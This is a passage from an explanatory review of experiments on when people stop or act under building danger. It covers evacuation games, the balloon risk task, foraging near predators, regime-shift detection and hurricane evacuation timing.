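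The most striking figure is the 0.75 success rate for majority vote in groups of 25. Nguyen and colleagues compare it with Condorcet's jury theorem. If each member is right more than half the time and members err independently, a majority is right more often than a single member, and its advantage grows with group size. With individuals right 60.4% of the time, the theorem predicts success rates of 0.69 for groups of 5 and 0.86 for groups of 25. Both observed rates are lower, and the groups of 5 did no better than individuals. Since all members watched the same P, they tended to be wrong together, which removes much of the benefit of voting.

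The comparison with individuals is also uneven. Their rate of 0.604 includes fifteen trials with only 5 beds for 50 people, so at least 45 people were bound to fail if the disaster struck. When there was a bed for everybody, individuals reached 0.776, slightly above the majority groups of 25, although the rate for those groups also combines trials with different numbers of beds.

The 0.75 estimate is also imprecise. Each group of 25 moved together, so fourteen majority trials with two groups each produced only 28 group outcomes, of which 21 were good. At the individual rate, we would expect 17. Even if the outcomes were independent, 21 or more would be good by chance about 8% of the time, and they were not independent because both groups faced the same disaster in each trial.

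Success rates also depend on how many trials under each rule ended in a strike, which the researchers did not report. A rule that encourages early exits could therefore look good or bad because of how many strikes its groups happened to face.

Finally, the researchers reassigned the groups after trial 23, and from then on the same two groups of 25 faced every large-group trial. The group with the five people who scored best on their own did better than the other under both first-to-go and majority vote. The screen showed each member's rank, and in the stronger group the higher-ranked members tended to vote earlier (a rank correlation of 0.62 under last-to-go and 0.58 under majority vote). Nguyen and colleagues suggest that weaker players were waiting for stronger ones to lead. The other group showed no significant link between rank and voting time. With only one group of each kind, the difference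 could come from who happened to be in them.

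## Do people also stop too early in other tasks where danger builds up?

The early exits in the evacuation experiments might be specific to that game. Psychologists and economists have studied similar choices in tasks involving balloons, ponds, predators and investments, and for most of these the best moment to stop can also be computed.

### The balloon task

In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART), a person clicks to pump up a balloon on a computer screen. Each pump adds 5 cents to a temporary bank. The person can stop at any time and keep the money, but loses it if the balloon bursts first. *Evaluation of a Behavioral Measure of Risk Taking* (Lejuez et al., 2002) introduced the task. Each participant inflated 90 balloons in three colours. The blue ones, which most later studies use, burst at a random pump between 1 and 128, with every pump equally likely. Participants did not know this.

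Count the pay for one pump as one point. A plan to stop after k pumps succeeds if the bursting point lies beyond k, which happens with probability (128 − k)/128, so

expected gain = k(128 − k)/128.

The factors k and 128 − k add up to 128, so their product is largest when they are equal. The best plan is therefore 64 pumps, with an expected gain of 32 points.

Calculating one pump at a time gives the same answer. After 63 safe pumps, 65 possible bursting points remain, so the next pump gains 1 point with probability 64/65 and loses 63 points with probability 1/65. The average gain is 1/65 of a point. After 64 safe pumps, the next one loses 1/64 of a point on average.

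Real participants stop far short of 64. The usual score is between 26 and 35 pumps, as De Groot (2020), in *Burst Beliefs*, reports in a review of the task's problems. A plan of 30 pumps has an expected gain of 23 points, which gives up 9 of the 32 available. The original experiment also had balloons that burst much sooner:

| Balloon | Last possible burst | Best plan | Average stop | Expected gain of that stop, as a share of the best |
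|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 8 | 4 | 3.5 | 98% |
| Yellow | 32 | 16 | 11 | 90% |
| Blue | 128 | 64 | 28 | 68% |

People came closest to the optimum on the balloon that was most dangerous per pump and did worst on the safest one.

Part of the gap comes from how researchers calculate the score. They leave out every balloon that burst, because nobody knows how many pumps the person had planned. Suppose someone plans 40 pumps on half the balloons and 80 on the other half, an average of 60. The shorter plan succeeds 69% of the time and the longer one 38%, so the successful balloons average only 54 pumps. The distortion grows as a person's plans vary more, and someone who always planned 64 would score 64. Plans would have to vary widely for a true average of 64 to produce a score of 28.

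Researchers can avoid the distortion by asking people to choose the number of pumps in advance and having the computer carry them out. People then come much closer to the optimum. De Groot cites two studies in which participants chose a number, saw where every balloon would have burst and got no advice on strategy. They averaged 61.9 and 58.5 pumps. In *Clinical Depression and Punishment Sensitivity on the BART*, 30 healthy people averaged 63 pumps, while 30 people with depression averaged 51.

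The healthy group already averaged 65 pumps over the first five balloons, before experience could have taught them much. This doesn't necessarily show that people judge the balloon well once they can plan, because anyone who knows the range and picks its middle would choose 64 without considering the odds.

People may also score low in the ordinary version because clicking is tiring or because they want to finish sooner. Neither seems to matter much, since people still cashed in too early on the safest balloons when the balloons inflated by themselves, and when every trial lasted equally long regardless of when they stopped.

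### What people believe about the balloon

The instructions don't explain what makes the balloon burst, so participants have to form their own beliefs about it. *Modeling Behavior in a Clinically Diagnostic Sequential Risk-Taking Task* (Wallsten, Pleskac and Lejuez, 2005) compared several possible beliefs by fitting models to the choices of 58 people. In some models, the person correctly believes that each safe pump makes the next one more dangerous and is unsure only of the balloon's maximum size, while in others the person believes that every pump is equally likely to burst the balloon.

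Both kinds of model use Bayes' rule to learn from one balloon to the next. If the chance of bursting is the same on every pump, learning only requires counting pumps and bursts. Suppose a person starts as if they had already seen 50 pumps and one burst. They pump the first balloon 20 times and stop, so their estimate of the chance falls from 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. The second balloon bursts on its 30th pump, and the estimate rises to 2 in 100.

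Bayesian learning fitted the choices better than a simple rule of raising or lowering a target after each result. Models in which participants assumed a constant chance of the balloon bursting fitted better than models in which they correctly assumed that the chance rises with each pump. So the participants seem to have learned in a roughly Bayesian way, but under the mistaken assumption that the chance was constant.

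However, that mistake does not explain why people stop early. Someone who always stops after 30 pumps bursts about 23% of their balloons and makes 26.6 pumps per balloon on average, so they see one burst in every 113 pumps. If that were a constant chance, they should keep pumping until the bank held 112 points. As they pumped further, they would see bursts more often and lower their target, until it matched the number of pumps they were already making, at about 85. With enough experience, a person who believed the chance was constant and valued each point equally would pump too much.

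Something else must hold people back. They may start with a pessimistic belief that 30 balloons don't correct, or they may care less about the next 5 cents as the bank grows. The models allow for both.

The evidence that people have the wrong picture of the task is also weaker than it first appears. De Groot notes that when a later study simulated players with known learning parameters, fitting the best of these models did not reliably recover those parameters. Pleskac (2004), in *Evaluating Cognitive Sequential Risk-Taking Models*, worried that the constant-chance models might be flexible enough to fit almost any behaviour, and designed a new task to test this.

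### Fishing with the odds in view

In Pleskac's task, a pond holds one blue fish and many red ones, and each cast hooks a fish at random. A red fish earns 5 cents, and the blue one ends the trip and wipes out its earnings. In some rounds the player keeps the red fish, so the blue one becomes easier to hook with every cast, as with the balloon. In other rounds the player throws them back, so the chance stays the same. The player can see how many fish are in the pond on sunny days but not on cloudy ones.

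With 128 fish in the ponds where players kept their catch and 65 in the others, the best plan was about 64 casts in all four conditions. The 71 participants made 30 trips in each and averaged far fewer casts on the trips that did not end with the blue fish:

| | Fish visible | Fish hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Player keeps the fish | 39.0 | 31.6 |
| Player throws them back | 32.2 | 28.1 |

Showing people the odds moved them toward the optimum, but it closed only about a quarter of the gap when they kept the fish and a tenth when they threw them back, so not knowing the odds can't be the main reason people stop early here. These averages are distorted downward in the same way as the balloon scores, though the distortion would affect both columns.

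Participants knew whether the fish went back into the pond, which helped them understand the task correctly. Among models in which the player plans the number of casts in advance, those that assumed a correct understanding fitted 46 of 70 people better when they kept the fish, and 44 of 68 when they threw them back, even with the numbers hidden. Vague instructions may therefore explain much of the confusion in the balloon task.

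Güney, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) added ponds that become safer as the trip goes on in *Catch and Spawn*. This matters for evacuation, where a threat can also recede. Their 272 participants cast more often when the danger was falling than when it was constant or rising, particularly when they knew the odds. When they did not know the odds, they were more cautious and hardly responded to the falling danger.

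### Is stopping at 30 a mistake?

Stopping at 64 pumps is optimal for someone who wants the highest average gain, but a person who dislikes risk might reasonably have a different goal. Sui, Dayan and Lloyd, in *Optimal Risk-Sensitive Behavior in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART)*, calculated how such a person should play. They used conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance that judges a plan only by the average of its worst outcomes.

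If a person judges plans only by the average of their worst half of outcomes, the best plan fixed in advance is 32 pumps, which is within the usual range of human scores. That plan fails a quarter of the time, so its worst half is an even mix of zeros and 32s, which averages 16 points. A plan of 64 pumps fails half the time, so its worst half is all zeros.

Stopping at 30 pumps can be the right choice for a cautious person facing a single balloon, but it is harder to defend over a whole session. If two people play the same 30 blue balloons, one always planning 64 pumps and the other always planning 32, the person planning 64 earns more in over nine sessions out of ten. A cautious person who thought about the total would therefore pump more than one who treated each balloon as a separate gamble. In the fishing task, Pleskac paid people for one randomly chosen trip per condition, which gave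 them more reason to be cautious on every trip.

Every pump of the balloon carries some risk, so how far to go depends partly on a person's attitude to risk. In the safe window of the evacuation experiments, a bed is guaranteed, so leaving at once is no better than waiting, whatever a person's attitude to risk.

Results from different balloon studies are also hard to compare because researchers set up the task in many different ways. Frey, Pantoja and Lob (2026) found this in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing 20 Years of Evidence*, which combined 220 studies with 51,932 participants. They also found that the task is a limited measure of a person's willingness to take risks. That weakens claims about individuals more than it weakens the finding that people stop before 64 pumps, which studies using the standard version have repeatedly shown.

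### Collecting food near a predator

Danger can also make people slow to act. Bach (2015), in *Anxiety-Like Behavioural Inhibition Is Normative under Environmental Threat-Reward Correlations*, adapted a test used on rats, in which an animal can fetch food but sometimes gets a shock. In the first experiment, 20 people played a computer game on a grid of four squares. The player sat in a safe square opposite a sleeping predator. In each round, six tokens appeared one after another on the other two squares, and each vanished after a random time. The player had to leave the safe square to collect a token, and lost all the tokens from that round if the predator woke and caught them outside.

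The predator's colour indicated how readily it woke. Over 100 milliseconds outside the safe square, the chance was 10%, 20% or 30%.

Whether a token is worth the risk depends on the predator and on how many tokens the player could lose. If it is worth the risk, the player should go immediately, because waiting doesn't change the danger of the trip but makes it more likely that the token will be gone.

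Participants sensibly fetched fewer tokens when the predator was more dangerous or they had more to lose. But when they did go for a token, they started later in those conditions. The delay had almost no benefit. Waiting gave them no useful information, and players who hesitated were no more accurate in choosing left or right. An extra 100 milliseconds of hesitation was associated with a return to safety less than 1 millisecond faster.

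Bach's explanation is that people brought an expectation from outside the game. In nature, a predator may notice the same food as its prey, watch the spot for a while and then lose interest, so danger may be highest just after food appears. Bach proved that under these assumptions, the best delay before approaching the food is longer when the predator is more dangerous, which matches what the players did.

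A general habit of slowing down when a mistake would have serious consequences predicts much the same pattern, so the match does not show that players held that belief. Bach ruled out several other explanations, including that the hesitation is a reflex to predators. In another experiment, 22 people played a game with the same odds in which they moved a lever and "static" could wipe out their tokens. They also slowed down as the danger rose, although they were faster overall (501 milliseconds on average, against 576).

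Researchers have used other predator games to test how closely people follow a computed optimum over a longer series of choices. In 2019, Korn and Bach reported that people's choices followed both the optimal policy and a short-sighted rule based on the immediate chance of meeting a predator. Golowin, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Feature Modulation Shapes Human Decision Policies in Approach–Avoidance Conflicts*, used a related game with 29 participants. Each player had to survive up to eight days in each of 72 forests without running out of energy. Waiting used 1 energy point a day. Foraging gained 1 or 2 points if it succeeded and lost 2 if it failed, and players lost a further 3 if they met a predator. The screen showed the day's chances before each choice.

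The researchers found the best action in every situation by working backwards from the last day, as one can for an evacuation. Suppose a player in a forest without predators has 2 energy points and two days left. Each day's weather is equally likely to be good, with a 2/3 chance of finding food, or poor, with a 2/5 chance. If the player waits today, they will have 1 point tomorrow and must then forage to survive, with an average chance of 53%. If they forage today and find food, they can safely wait tomorrow. They should therefore forage today if the weather is good, because their chance of survival is 67%, and wait if it is poor, because foraging would give them only a 40% chance.

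Players whose choices followed the optimal values more closely survived in more forests (correlation 0.49). With 29 players, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about 0.15 and 0.73.

In some forests, the optimal policy favoured taking the option with more food and more danger, and in others it favoured avoiding that option. Where avoidance was better, players gave less weight to the chance of finding food, and their choices followed the optimal values more closely. Golowin and colleagues conclude that people adapt by changing how much weight they give each piece of information, without needing to switch strategies.

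### Stopping when nothing can go wrong

People can also stop too early when there is no danger. In the secretary problem, an employer interviews candidates one at a time in random order and must accept or reject each on the spot. The employer can tell only how each candidate ranks against the earlier ones, and succeeds only by hiring the best candidate. The best policy is to reject a certain number of candidates to learn the standard, then accept the first one who is better than all of them.

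With ten candidates, the employer should reject the first three, which gives a 39.9% chance of hiring the best. Rejecting only two lowers the chance to 36.6%, and rejecting only one lowers it to 28.3%. With many candidates, the employer should reject the first 37% or so.

People can learn to stop well in such problems if the conditions repeat. In *Learning When to Stop Searching* (Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues, 2020), people searched repeatedly among values drawn from the same distribution, so they could learn what a good value looked like. After only a few games, their thresholds were close to optimal. The balloon task also repeats, but people learn much less from each burst. For example, a burst at pump 20 is little evidence about whether 64 pumps would be a good plan.

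Wrong expectations about future options can make people stop too early or too late. Suppose a seller receives offers that are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 dollars, and must accept or reject each at once. With one more offer to come, the seller should accept anything above 50, the average of the final offer. With two to come, the threshold is 62.5, and with three it is about 69.5. A pessimist who thinks offers only go up to 80 would use thresholds of 40, 50 and 56, and would stop too early. An optimist who thinks they go up to 120 would use 60, 75 and 83, and would often stop too late. In *Biased Expectations about Future Choice Options Predict Sequential Economic Decisions*, van de Wouw, McKay and Furl (2024) found both errors and traced them to such expectations.

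### Waiting to invest

In investment experiments, a project's future value is uncertain and the opportunity to invest can disappear. Suppose a project costs 60 and is worth 70 now. There is a 10% chance that the opportunity will disappear before the next period. If it doesn't, the project will then be worth either 90 or 60, with equal probability. Investing now earns 10. A person who waits will invest only if the value rises to 90, so waiting earns 0.9 × 0.5 × 30 = 13.5 on average. Waiting is better as long as the chance of losing the opportunity is below one in three.

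Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009), in *Learning to Wait*, tested a continuous version of this choice. The best policy is to invest when the value first exceeds the cost by a certain premium, which depends on how the value moves and how quickly opportunities expire. When the best premium was low, people invested at close to the optimal value. When it was higher, they invested too soon, though they waited longer in conditions with a higher best premium. By the last 20 periods, they had moved closer to the optimum.

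In the same economists' experiment with competing investors, students who decided alone also invested too soon. The typical values at which people invest have the same flaw as the balloon scores, because an opportunity can vanish while a student is still waiting. The data then don't show how long that student would have waited, and the most patient students' choices are missing most often.

### Which way do the errors go?

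| Task | What people could see | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Balloon, one pump at a time | Nothing about the odds | Stop too early, at 26–35 pumps instead of 64 |
| Balloon, number chosen in advance | Where each balloon would have burst | Close to the best plan |
| Fishing, fish hidden | Whether the fish go back | Stop too early, at 28–32 casts instead of 64 |
| Fishing, fish visible | The exact odds | Stop too early, at 32–39 casts instead of 64 |
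| Tokens near a predator | A colour for the threat level | Start too late |
| Repeated secretary problem | Results of earlier games | Small after a few games |
| Investing alone | The project's current value | Invest too early when patience pays most |

Most of these errors favour the safer or more certain option, whether that means acting early or late. People are too quick to cash in a balloon or invest in a profitable project, which secures a gain, and too slow to leave a safe square, which exposes them to danger. Early exits in the evacuation experiments fit this pattern because the shelter removes the risk of the worst loss. Secretary-type problems are an exception, because the error depends on what people expect of later offers and can go either way.

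Seeing the probability made people bolder in both fishing studies, but in the one where the optimum is known, most of the gap between their choices and the optimum remained. The UCSB participants saw the strike likelihood on their screens from the first half-second, and some still left immediately.

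## Do people misjudge the danger, or judge it well and act badly on it?

A person can leave at the wrong time because of a belief error or an action error. A belief error is a wrong estimate of the danger, as when a household thinks a storm has an 80% chance of hitting but the evidence supports only 40%. An action error is a poor choice based on a sound estimate, as when the household correctly estimates a 40% chance but leaves at once, although it could safely wait an hour for the next forecast. Either error can lead the household to leave at the same time.

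Participants in the UCSB experiments could see the strike likelihood, P, on screen, so their early exits were mostly errors in how they acted, although they still had to guess how much P tends to change. Outside the laboratory, people must often estimate P as well, from ambiguous signs.

### Noticing that something has changed

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, tested how well people detect a change. A computer draws coloured balls, at first from a "red" urn with mostly red balls. Before each draw, there is a fixed chance that it switches permanently to a "blue" urn with mostly blue balls. After each ball, participants state the probability that the switch has happened. A blue ball is a warning sign, but the red urn contains some blue balls too. Participants know the mix in both urns and the chance of a switch, so their answers can be compared with the exact probability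 from Bayes' rule.

Suppose the first two balls are both blue. In a noisy, stable system, the urns are 60% one colour and 40% the other, and the chance of a switch is 5% per draw. In a precise, unstable system, the urns are split 90 to 10 and the chance of a switch is 20%. Two blue balls can come about in three ways:

| | Noisy and stable | Precise and unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Switch before the first ball | 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0180 | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.1620 |
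| Switch before the second ball | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.0114 | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0144 |
| No switch | 0.95² × 0.4² = 0.1444 | 0.8² × 0.1² = 0.0064 |
| Probability of a switch | 0.0294 / 0.1738 = 17% | 0.1764 / 0.1828 = 96% |

The same two balls should leave a person fairly calm in one system and almost certain in the other. Someone who answers 60% in both overreacts in the first and underreacts in the second.

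People lean toward that uniform answer. In the first experiment, 40 participants at the University of Chicago each judged 18 sequences of ten balls. After a blue ball, the typical participant raised the estimate by 8 percentage points, half the 16 points required by Bayes' rule. The shortfall was largest where the signals were precise and switches were common. Massey and Wu called this pattern system neglect, meaning that people respond mainly to the signals and too little to the system that produces them.

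Some of this could be an artefact, because a person who should say 98% has far more room to guess too low than too high. The second experiment dealt with that by pairing different sequences for which the correct answers are nearly the same. For example, three red balls followed by three blue ones in a noisy, stable system give a 41% chance of a switch, as do red, red, blue, red, blue, red in a more precise and less stable one. People still put the probability too high when the system was noisy and stable and too low when it was precise and unstable. Of 32 participants, 29 showed this pattern in most comparisons.

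In the third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball, so they had to act on their beliefs. The best rule is to predict blue once the blue urn is more likely than not. In the most precise and unstable system, the Bayesian probability of a switch to the blue urn averaged 90% when people first predicted blue. In the noisiest and most stable system, it averaged 11%.

The 11% overstates how prone people were to react too early. In that system, a Bayesian who sees only blue balls from the start would need seven before predicting blue, so almost any blue prediction, even one made on a whim, counts as far too early. The 90% is harder to explain away, because in the system it comes from, a single blue ball at any point makes a switch at least 69% likely. Many people must have waited for more evidence than they needed.

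### How much old news should count

When the world can change, old evidence should lose weight, and it should lose weight faster when changes are more frequent. Suppose that with the 90-to-10 urns, five red balls come up, then a blue one. If the urn could never change and both urns were equally likely at the start, the chance that the last ball came from the blue urn would be about 1 in 6,600. With a 10% chance of a switch per draw, it is 53%, because the five red balls can't rule out a switch just before the sixth draw. With a 2% chance of a switch, it is 17%.

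People adjust in the right direction but far too little. In *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, Wang, Wu and Wu (2026) had 30 people do the urn task in a brain scanner and estimated the switch probability implied by their answers. Participants treated a 1% chance of a switch as about 3.7% and a 10% chance as about 6.5%, so a tenfold difference shrank to less than twofold. In effect, they discounted old evidence too quickly when switches were rare and too slowly when they were more common.

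People could do better without working through Bayes' rule. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) tried a much simpler rule that starts at the chance of a switch, adds a fixed amount after each blue ball and makes another fixed adjustment after each red one. With well-chosen amounts, this comes within 3 to 9 percentage points of the Bayesian answer on a typical ball. But the right amounts depend heavily on the system. The best increase after a blue ball is 5 points in the noisiest, most stable system and 58 points in the most precise, least stable one.

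Li and colleagues also tested whether practice teaches people to react by the right amount. Each of 240 students stayed in one system for 20 sequences and was told after each one whether and when the switch had happened. They earned $11.05 on average. A Bayesian would have earned $12.95, and someone who answered 50% every time would have earned $8.00. Practice weakened system neglect only modestly, and most of the improvement came where the signals were precise. Where signals were less precise, the feedback helped little because the response that would have paid best on one sequence often did badly on the next.

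This suggests that someone who reacts the same way to all news of a storm will be too alarmed by a noisy forecast of a slow threat and too relaxed about a clear forecast of a fast one.

### When the probability is on the screen

People show a similar insensitivity when they act, even when the danger is visible. In *Wait and See or Take Preventive Action?*, Tan and Basten (2026) gave 180 students in China an imaginary machine that earned 1 yuan per stage. Its chance of breaking rose by a random amount at every stage, and the screen showed the current chance. A student could pay 1 yuan to end the round safely, or wait and risk losing 4, 6 or 10 yuan.

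A student who waits one more stage and then pays breaks even if the machine survives, because the extra yuan earned covers the 1 yuan payment. Compared with that outcome, paying now costs 1 yuan, and waiting costs on average the chance of a breakdown times the loss. The student should therefore pay once the chance of a breakdown is above 1 divided by the loss, which is 25%, 17% or 10% depending on the size of the loss. This threshold doesn't depend on how fast the danger rises.

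| Loss from a breakdown | Largest rise in danger per stage | Best point to pay | Rounds ending in breakdown, best policy | Rounds ending in breakdown, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 points | 10% | 18% | 40% |
| 6 | 5 points | 17% | 43% | 45% |
| 4 | 5 points | 25% | 72% | 54% |
| 4 | 10 points | 25% | 45% | 50% |
| 4 | 15 points | 25% | 35% | 53% |

With a small loss and slowly rising danger, the students paid too early and had fewer breakdowns than under the best policy. With a large loss, they paid too late and had more than twice as many. Breakdown rates are better evidence than the level of danger at which students paid, because that measure leaves out every round in which the machine broke first, the same flaw as in the balloon scores. The typical level still shows the same pattern, at about 17% for a loss of 4 and 15% for a loss of 10, compared with 25% and 10% under the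 best policy.

People also became more likely to act simply because time had passed. In another version, the chance of a breakdown stayed at 10% at every stage, so the right choice never changed. Participants still paid increasingly often after several stages. Researchers and practitioners who work on machine maintenance behaved much like the students in the main experiment.

So both kinds of error can make people look hasty or slow, depending on the conditions the experimenter chose. In Massey and Wu's task people adjusted too little to the reliability of the signals and the rate of change, and in Tan and Basten's they adjusted too little to the size of the loss. The early exits in the 2015 experiment, where little depended on the first move, fit the pattern for small losses. The comparison is loose, since the machine could break at any stage, while the safe window carried no risk.

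### Errors that cancel or add up

Errors in judging the danger and errors in acting on it can also hide each other. *Decision Making Under Impending Regime Shifts* (Seifert, Ulu and Guha, 2023) compared prices in experimental insurance markets, where the risk could suddenly change, with the prices of a risk-neutral Bayesian. The prices showed system neglect when people initially thought a change unlikely, but not when they initially thought it likely.

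One model combines system neglect with prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and weigh losses more heavily than gains. Warning signs change people's attitude to risk as well as their beliefs. In the model, this change in risk attitude exaggerates the belief error when the prior is low and dampens it when the prior is high. With a high prior, an observer who saw only the prices might therefore conclude that people were judging the probabilities well.

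A follow-up by Guha, Seifert and Ulu (2024), *The Role of Environmental Instability in Detecting and Responding to Signals*, studied both probability judgments and prices, with the chance of a switch ranging from 2% to 98%. In their probability judgments, people underreacted more as this chance rose to 50%, and above 50% the pattern of system neglect reversed. The results for prices broadly matched the earlier ones.

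### When disasters are rare

Participants in the 2015 experiment faced a disaster in nearly half of their trials. Real disasters are far rarer, and most people exposed to a rare danger see nothing happen. If each round has a 1% chance of disaster, about 60% of people will see none in their first 50 rounds.

Ben Newell and colleagues built a simulated world to study choices under such risks. According to the University of New South Wales (UNSW, 2015), participants chose which of three villages to live in on each of 400 rounds. One was safe but paid little. Another paid more but had a disaster in about 10 of every 100 rounds, which hit a small share of the homes. In the third, disasters came about once in 100 rounds. Information about disasters could make people more willing to live in the riskier villages, perhaps because a full record of disasters also shows how many rounds pass without one.

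The researchers recommend messages that add up the events over long periods, because a small yearly risk accumulates. A 1% chance each year becomes a 26% chance of at least one event over 30 years.

A disaster that does happen can push people the other way. *The day after the disaster*, by Liang, Rakow and colleagues, combined seven such experiments with 841 participants. People left the affected region more after a single large disaster than after repeated small ones, although the overall risk was the same. This resembles the early exits that seemed to follow strikes at UCSB. If disasters are rare, people should therefore be complacent most of the time and alarmed just after a hit, and the UCSB participants were nearly always in the period just after a hit.

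### Why real households seem to leave late

With real hurricanes, officials mostly worry that people will leave late or not at all. When Katrina reached New Orleans in August 2005, tens of thousands of people were still in the city, a day after the mayor had ordered everyone out. The opposite happened a few weeks later, when so many people fled Hurricane Rita in Texas that traffic out of Houston stood still for hours. Departure times alone can't separate belief errors from action errors, because they don't show what probability people had in mind. Several differences between the laboratory and real hurricanes could lead people who leave early in experiments to leave late in real life, even if they think the same way in both.

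The simplest difference between the experiment and a real hurricane is the time available to leave. Participants who decided alone, with a bed for everyone, left at a mean likelihood of 0.65. *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* estimates that cautious officials facing a hurricane typically have to order people out at 24% or lower. Leaving at 65% looks hasty when people can safely wait longer, but it would look reckless in a hurricane, because the likelihood would seldom get that high before the last safe moment to leave.

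Travel time makes this worse. In the 2015 experiment, a click moved a person to the shelter at once. If the trip had taken 12 steps, the last safe moment to leave would have been about step 8 instead of step 20, and participants would have had much less news when they decided. Real travellers must also guess how long the trip will take, which depends on how many others leave at the same time.

Leaving also costs more. Suppose fuel, a hotel and lost wages add 3 points to the 2015 loss for leaving, whether or not the storm hits. Leaving then loses 5 points more than staying if the storm misses and saves only 1 point if it hits, so the likelihood of a strike that justifies leaving in a one-off decision rises from 1/3 to 5/6. A family with no savings may be right to stay at the same likelihood that leads its neighbours to leave. But if staying through a strike would lose 100 points instead of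 10, because the house may flood with people in it, the threshold drops to about 5%. Tan and Basten's students hardly moved their threshold when the loss grew, and households that behave the same way would wait too long where flooding is most dangerous.

Distrust of forecasts can also lead people to misjudge the danger. Most trips will be wasted for someone who obeys every such order, even if the forecasts are honest. If a household with a threshold of 1/3 concludes that forecasters exaggerate and halves the next probability it hears, it will stay put until the announced figure reaches 2/3. Showing people the probability, as the UCSB screens did, would not correct this belief error unless they also believed the number.

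## Why do people leave early when nothing presses them?

Neither risk aversion (a dislike of uncertain outcomes) nor loss aversion (a tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains) can explain why people take shelter during the safe window, when there is a bed for everyone. The comparison between Ann and Bob holds for any taste for risk, so a cautious person who hates the thought of losing all 10 points has no more reason to hurry than a reckless one.

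Both can explain exits after the window closes. In the earlier example, P is 0.4, the window has just closed, and the threat arrives before the next update with probability h. Someone who takes points at face value should wait if h is below one half. Suppose instead that a person minds losing all 10 points as much as losing 20. Leaving at once loses 3.6 on average. If they wait and the threat arrives, they lose 8 on average. If it doesn't arrive, P moves to 0.6 or 0.2 and they leave either way, losing 3.6 on average. They should therefore leave at once if there is any chance that the threat arrives first. For this person, leaving at a P of 0.4 is sensible at step 21 but a mistake at step 5.

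People who left in the safe window must have doubted they could leave safely later, cared about something besides points, or failed to think the choice through.

### Fear of missing the moment

A person who waits has to click in time, and may worry about being distracted or too slow. In the small example used for the optimal policy, waiting loses 3.1 points on average and leaving at once loses 3.6. Suppose a person who waits fails to act at the last safe moment with probability m, whatever the news, and stays home to the end, which loses 4 on average. Waiting then loses

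3.1(1 − m) + 4m = 3.1 + 0.9m,

which is less than 3.6 as long as m is below 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. A person would have to expect to miss the moment more often than not before leaving at once made sense.

People may be more likely to freeze when the danger rises suddenly. If they fail to leave only when P ends at 0.8, waiting is still better unless they fail on more than 71% of those occasions. The real limits in 2015 were probably higher, because a person who missed the end of the window could usually still leave a few steps later.

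The participants' measured speed suggests that they could have managed this. In 2012, Carlson and colleagues estimated a maximum evacuation rate of 37% per second once the disaster could strike. If everyone who stayed home in those seconds was trying to leave but was too slow, someone who began trying two seconds before the window closed would fail 40% of the time, and someone who began five seconds before would fail 10% of the time. The actual failure rates were probably lower, since some people chose to stay. The curve that Schlesinger and colleagues fitted to the 2015 data implies that only 12% of people still at home would fail to leave in a half-second step when a strike was certain.

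People may leave early because they overestimate their own slowness. This would fit the bursts of early exits after trials in which P jumped to 1, since many participants had just failed to get out in time. But someone worried about being too slow would leave a margin, perhaps by going at step 10, and would gain nothing more by going at step 1. Some participants clicked in the first step, too soon to have reacted to the screen, so they had probably decided before the trial began.

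### Doubts about the safe window

Some participants may not have believed that the disaster would hold off for 20 steps. Suppose it could arrive during that window with probability v. A person at home would then lose 4 points on average, so the arithmetic is the same as for a missed moment, and v would also have to exceed 0.56 to justify leaving early. The practice trials gave participants little reason for that much distrust. Someone who started with no idea how often the rule failed, and then saw it hold in all 16 practice trials, would put the chance of failure at 1/18, or about 6%.

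People can also rely on a promise of safety after very little experience. Sporrer, Brookes and colleagues (2023), in *Functional sophistication in human escape*, put 59 people in virtual reality, where they picked fruit while animals and other threats approached. A shelter stood 5 metres behind the bush. In the second experiment, 30 participants learned in a tutorial that an invisible force shield stopped objects from reaching them. When a panther first attacked, 3.3% ran for the shelter with the shield on, compared with 80% without it. After the researchers told participants that some panthers would stop if a person raised both hands, nobody ran for the shelter on first facing such a panther, compared with 86.7% of those facing an ordinary one.

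The participants did not relax completely. Behind the shield, they still picked fruit more slowly when the panther appeared (0.8 pieces per second, against 1.1 with no threat) and looked around more. Some sought shelter even when no threat had appeared. A shield is also less demanding to use than a safe window, because people have to watch for the moment the window ends.

Misreading the window is a more plausible explanation than distrusting it. The students who left early in runs 1, 3 and 4 of the 2012 experiment often did so after about 30 seconds, when the danger began in the runs with an uncertain end. A student who mixed up the two kinds of run, or had not understood the red box on the progress bar, would have left at that point. The likelihood may also have been high by then, in which case the timing is weak evidence that students misread the window. If misreading was the cause, early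 exits should become less common as people learn the display, and students did wait longer when the paths from runs 1 and 3 came back later in the session.

### Habits from trials where hurrying paid

In the 2015 trials with 5 beds, most decisions came at step 2, so anyone who wanted a bed had almost no time to read the screen before clicking. Nguyen and colleagues list what the summary between trials displayed, including the voting rule for the next trial, but they do not list the number of beds. Participants who clicked that quickly may therefore not have known whether there were 5 beds or 50.

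People lost little by clicking before reading. In the small example, getting one of 5 beds saves 0.4 points compared with having to stay home, and leaving too soon when there are 50 beds loses 0.5. Over the 15 individual trials with 5 beds and the 16 with 50, someone who always clicked at once would have lost slightly more than they gained, even if they won every race for a bed, but would hardly have noticed.

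Participants could have learned a similar habit of taking cover immediately from the practice trials, which had a button for leaving the shelter. This habit should have been strongest at the start of the main session, while one learned from the trials with 5 beds should have grown as participants completed more of those trials. The published analyses do not separate the two patterns.

Habit can't be the whole explanation, because students also left early in run 1 of the 2012 experiment. That was the first run of the session, so no earlier run could have taught them to rush for a bed.

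### Overreacting to the last disaster

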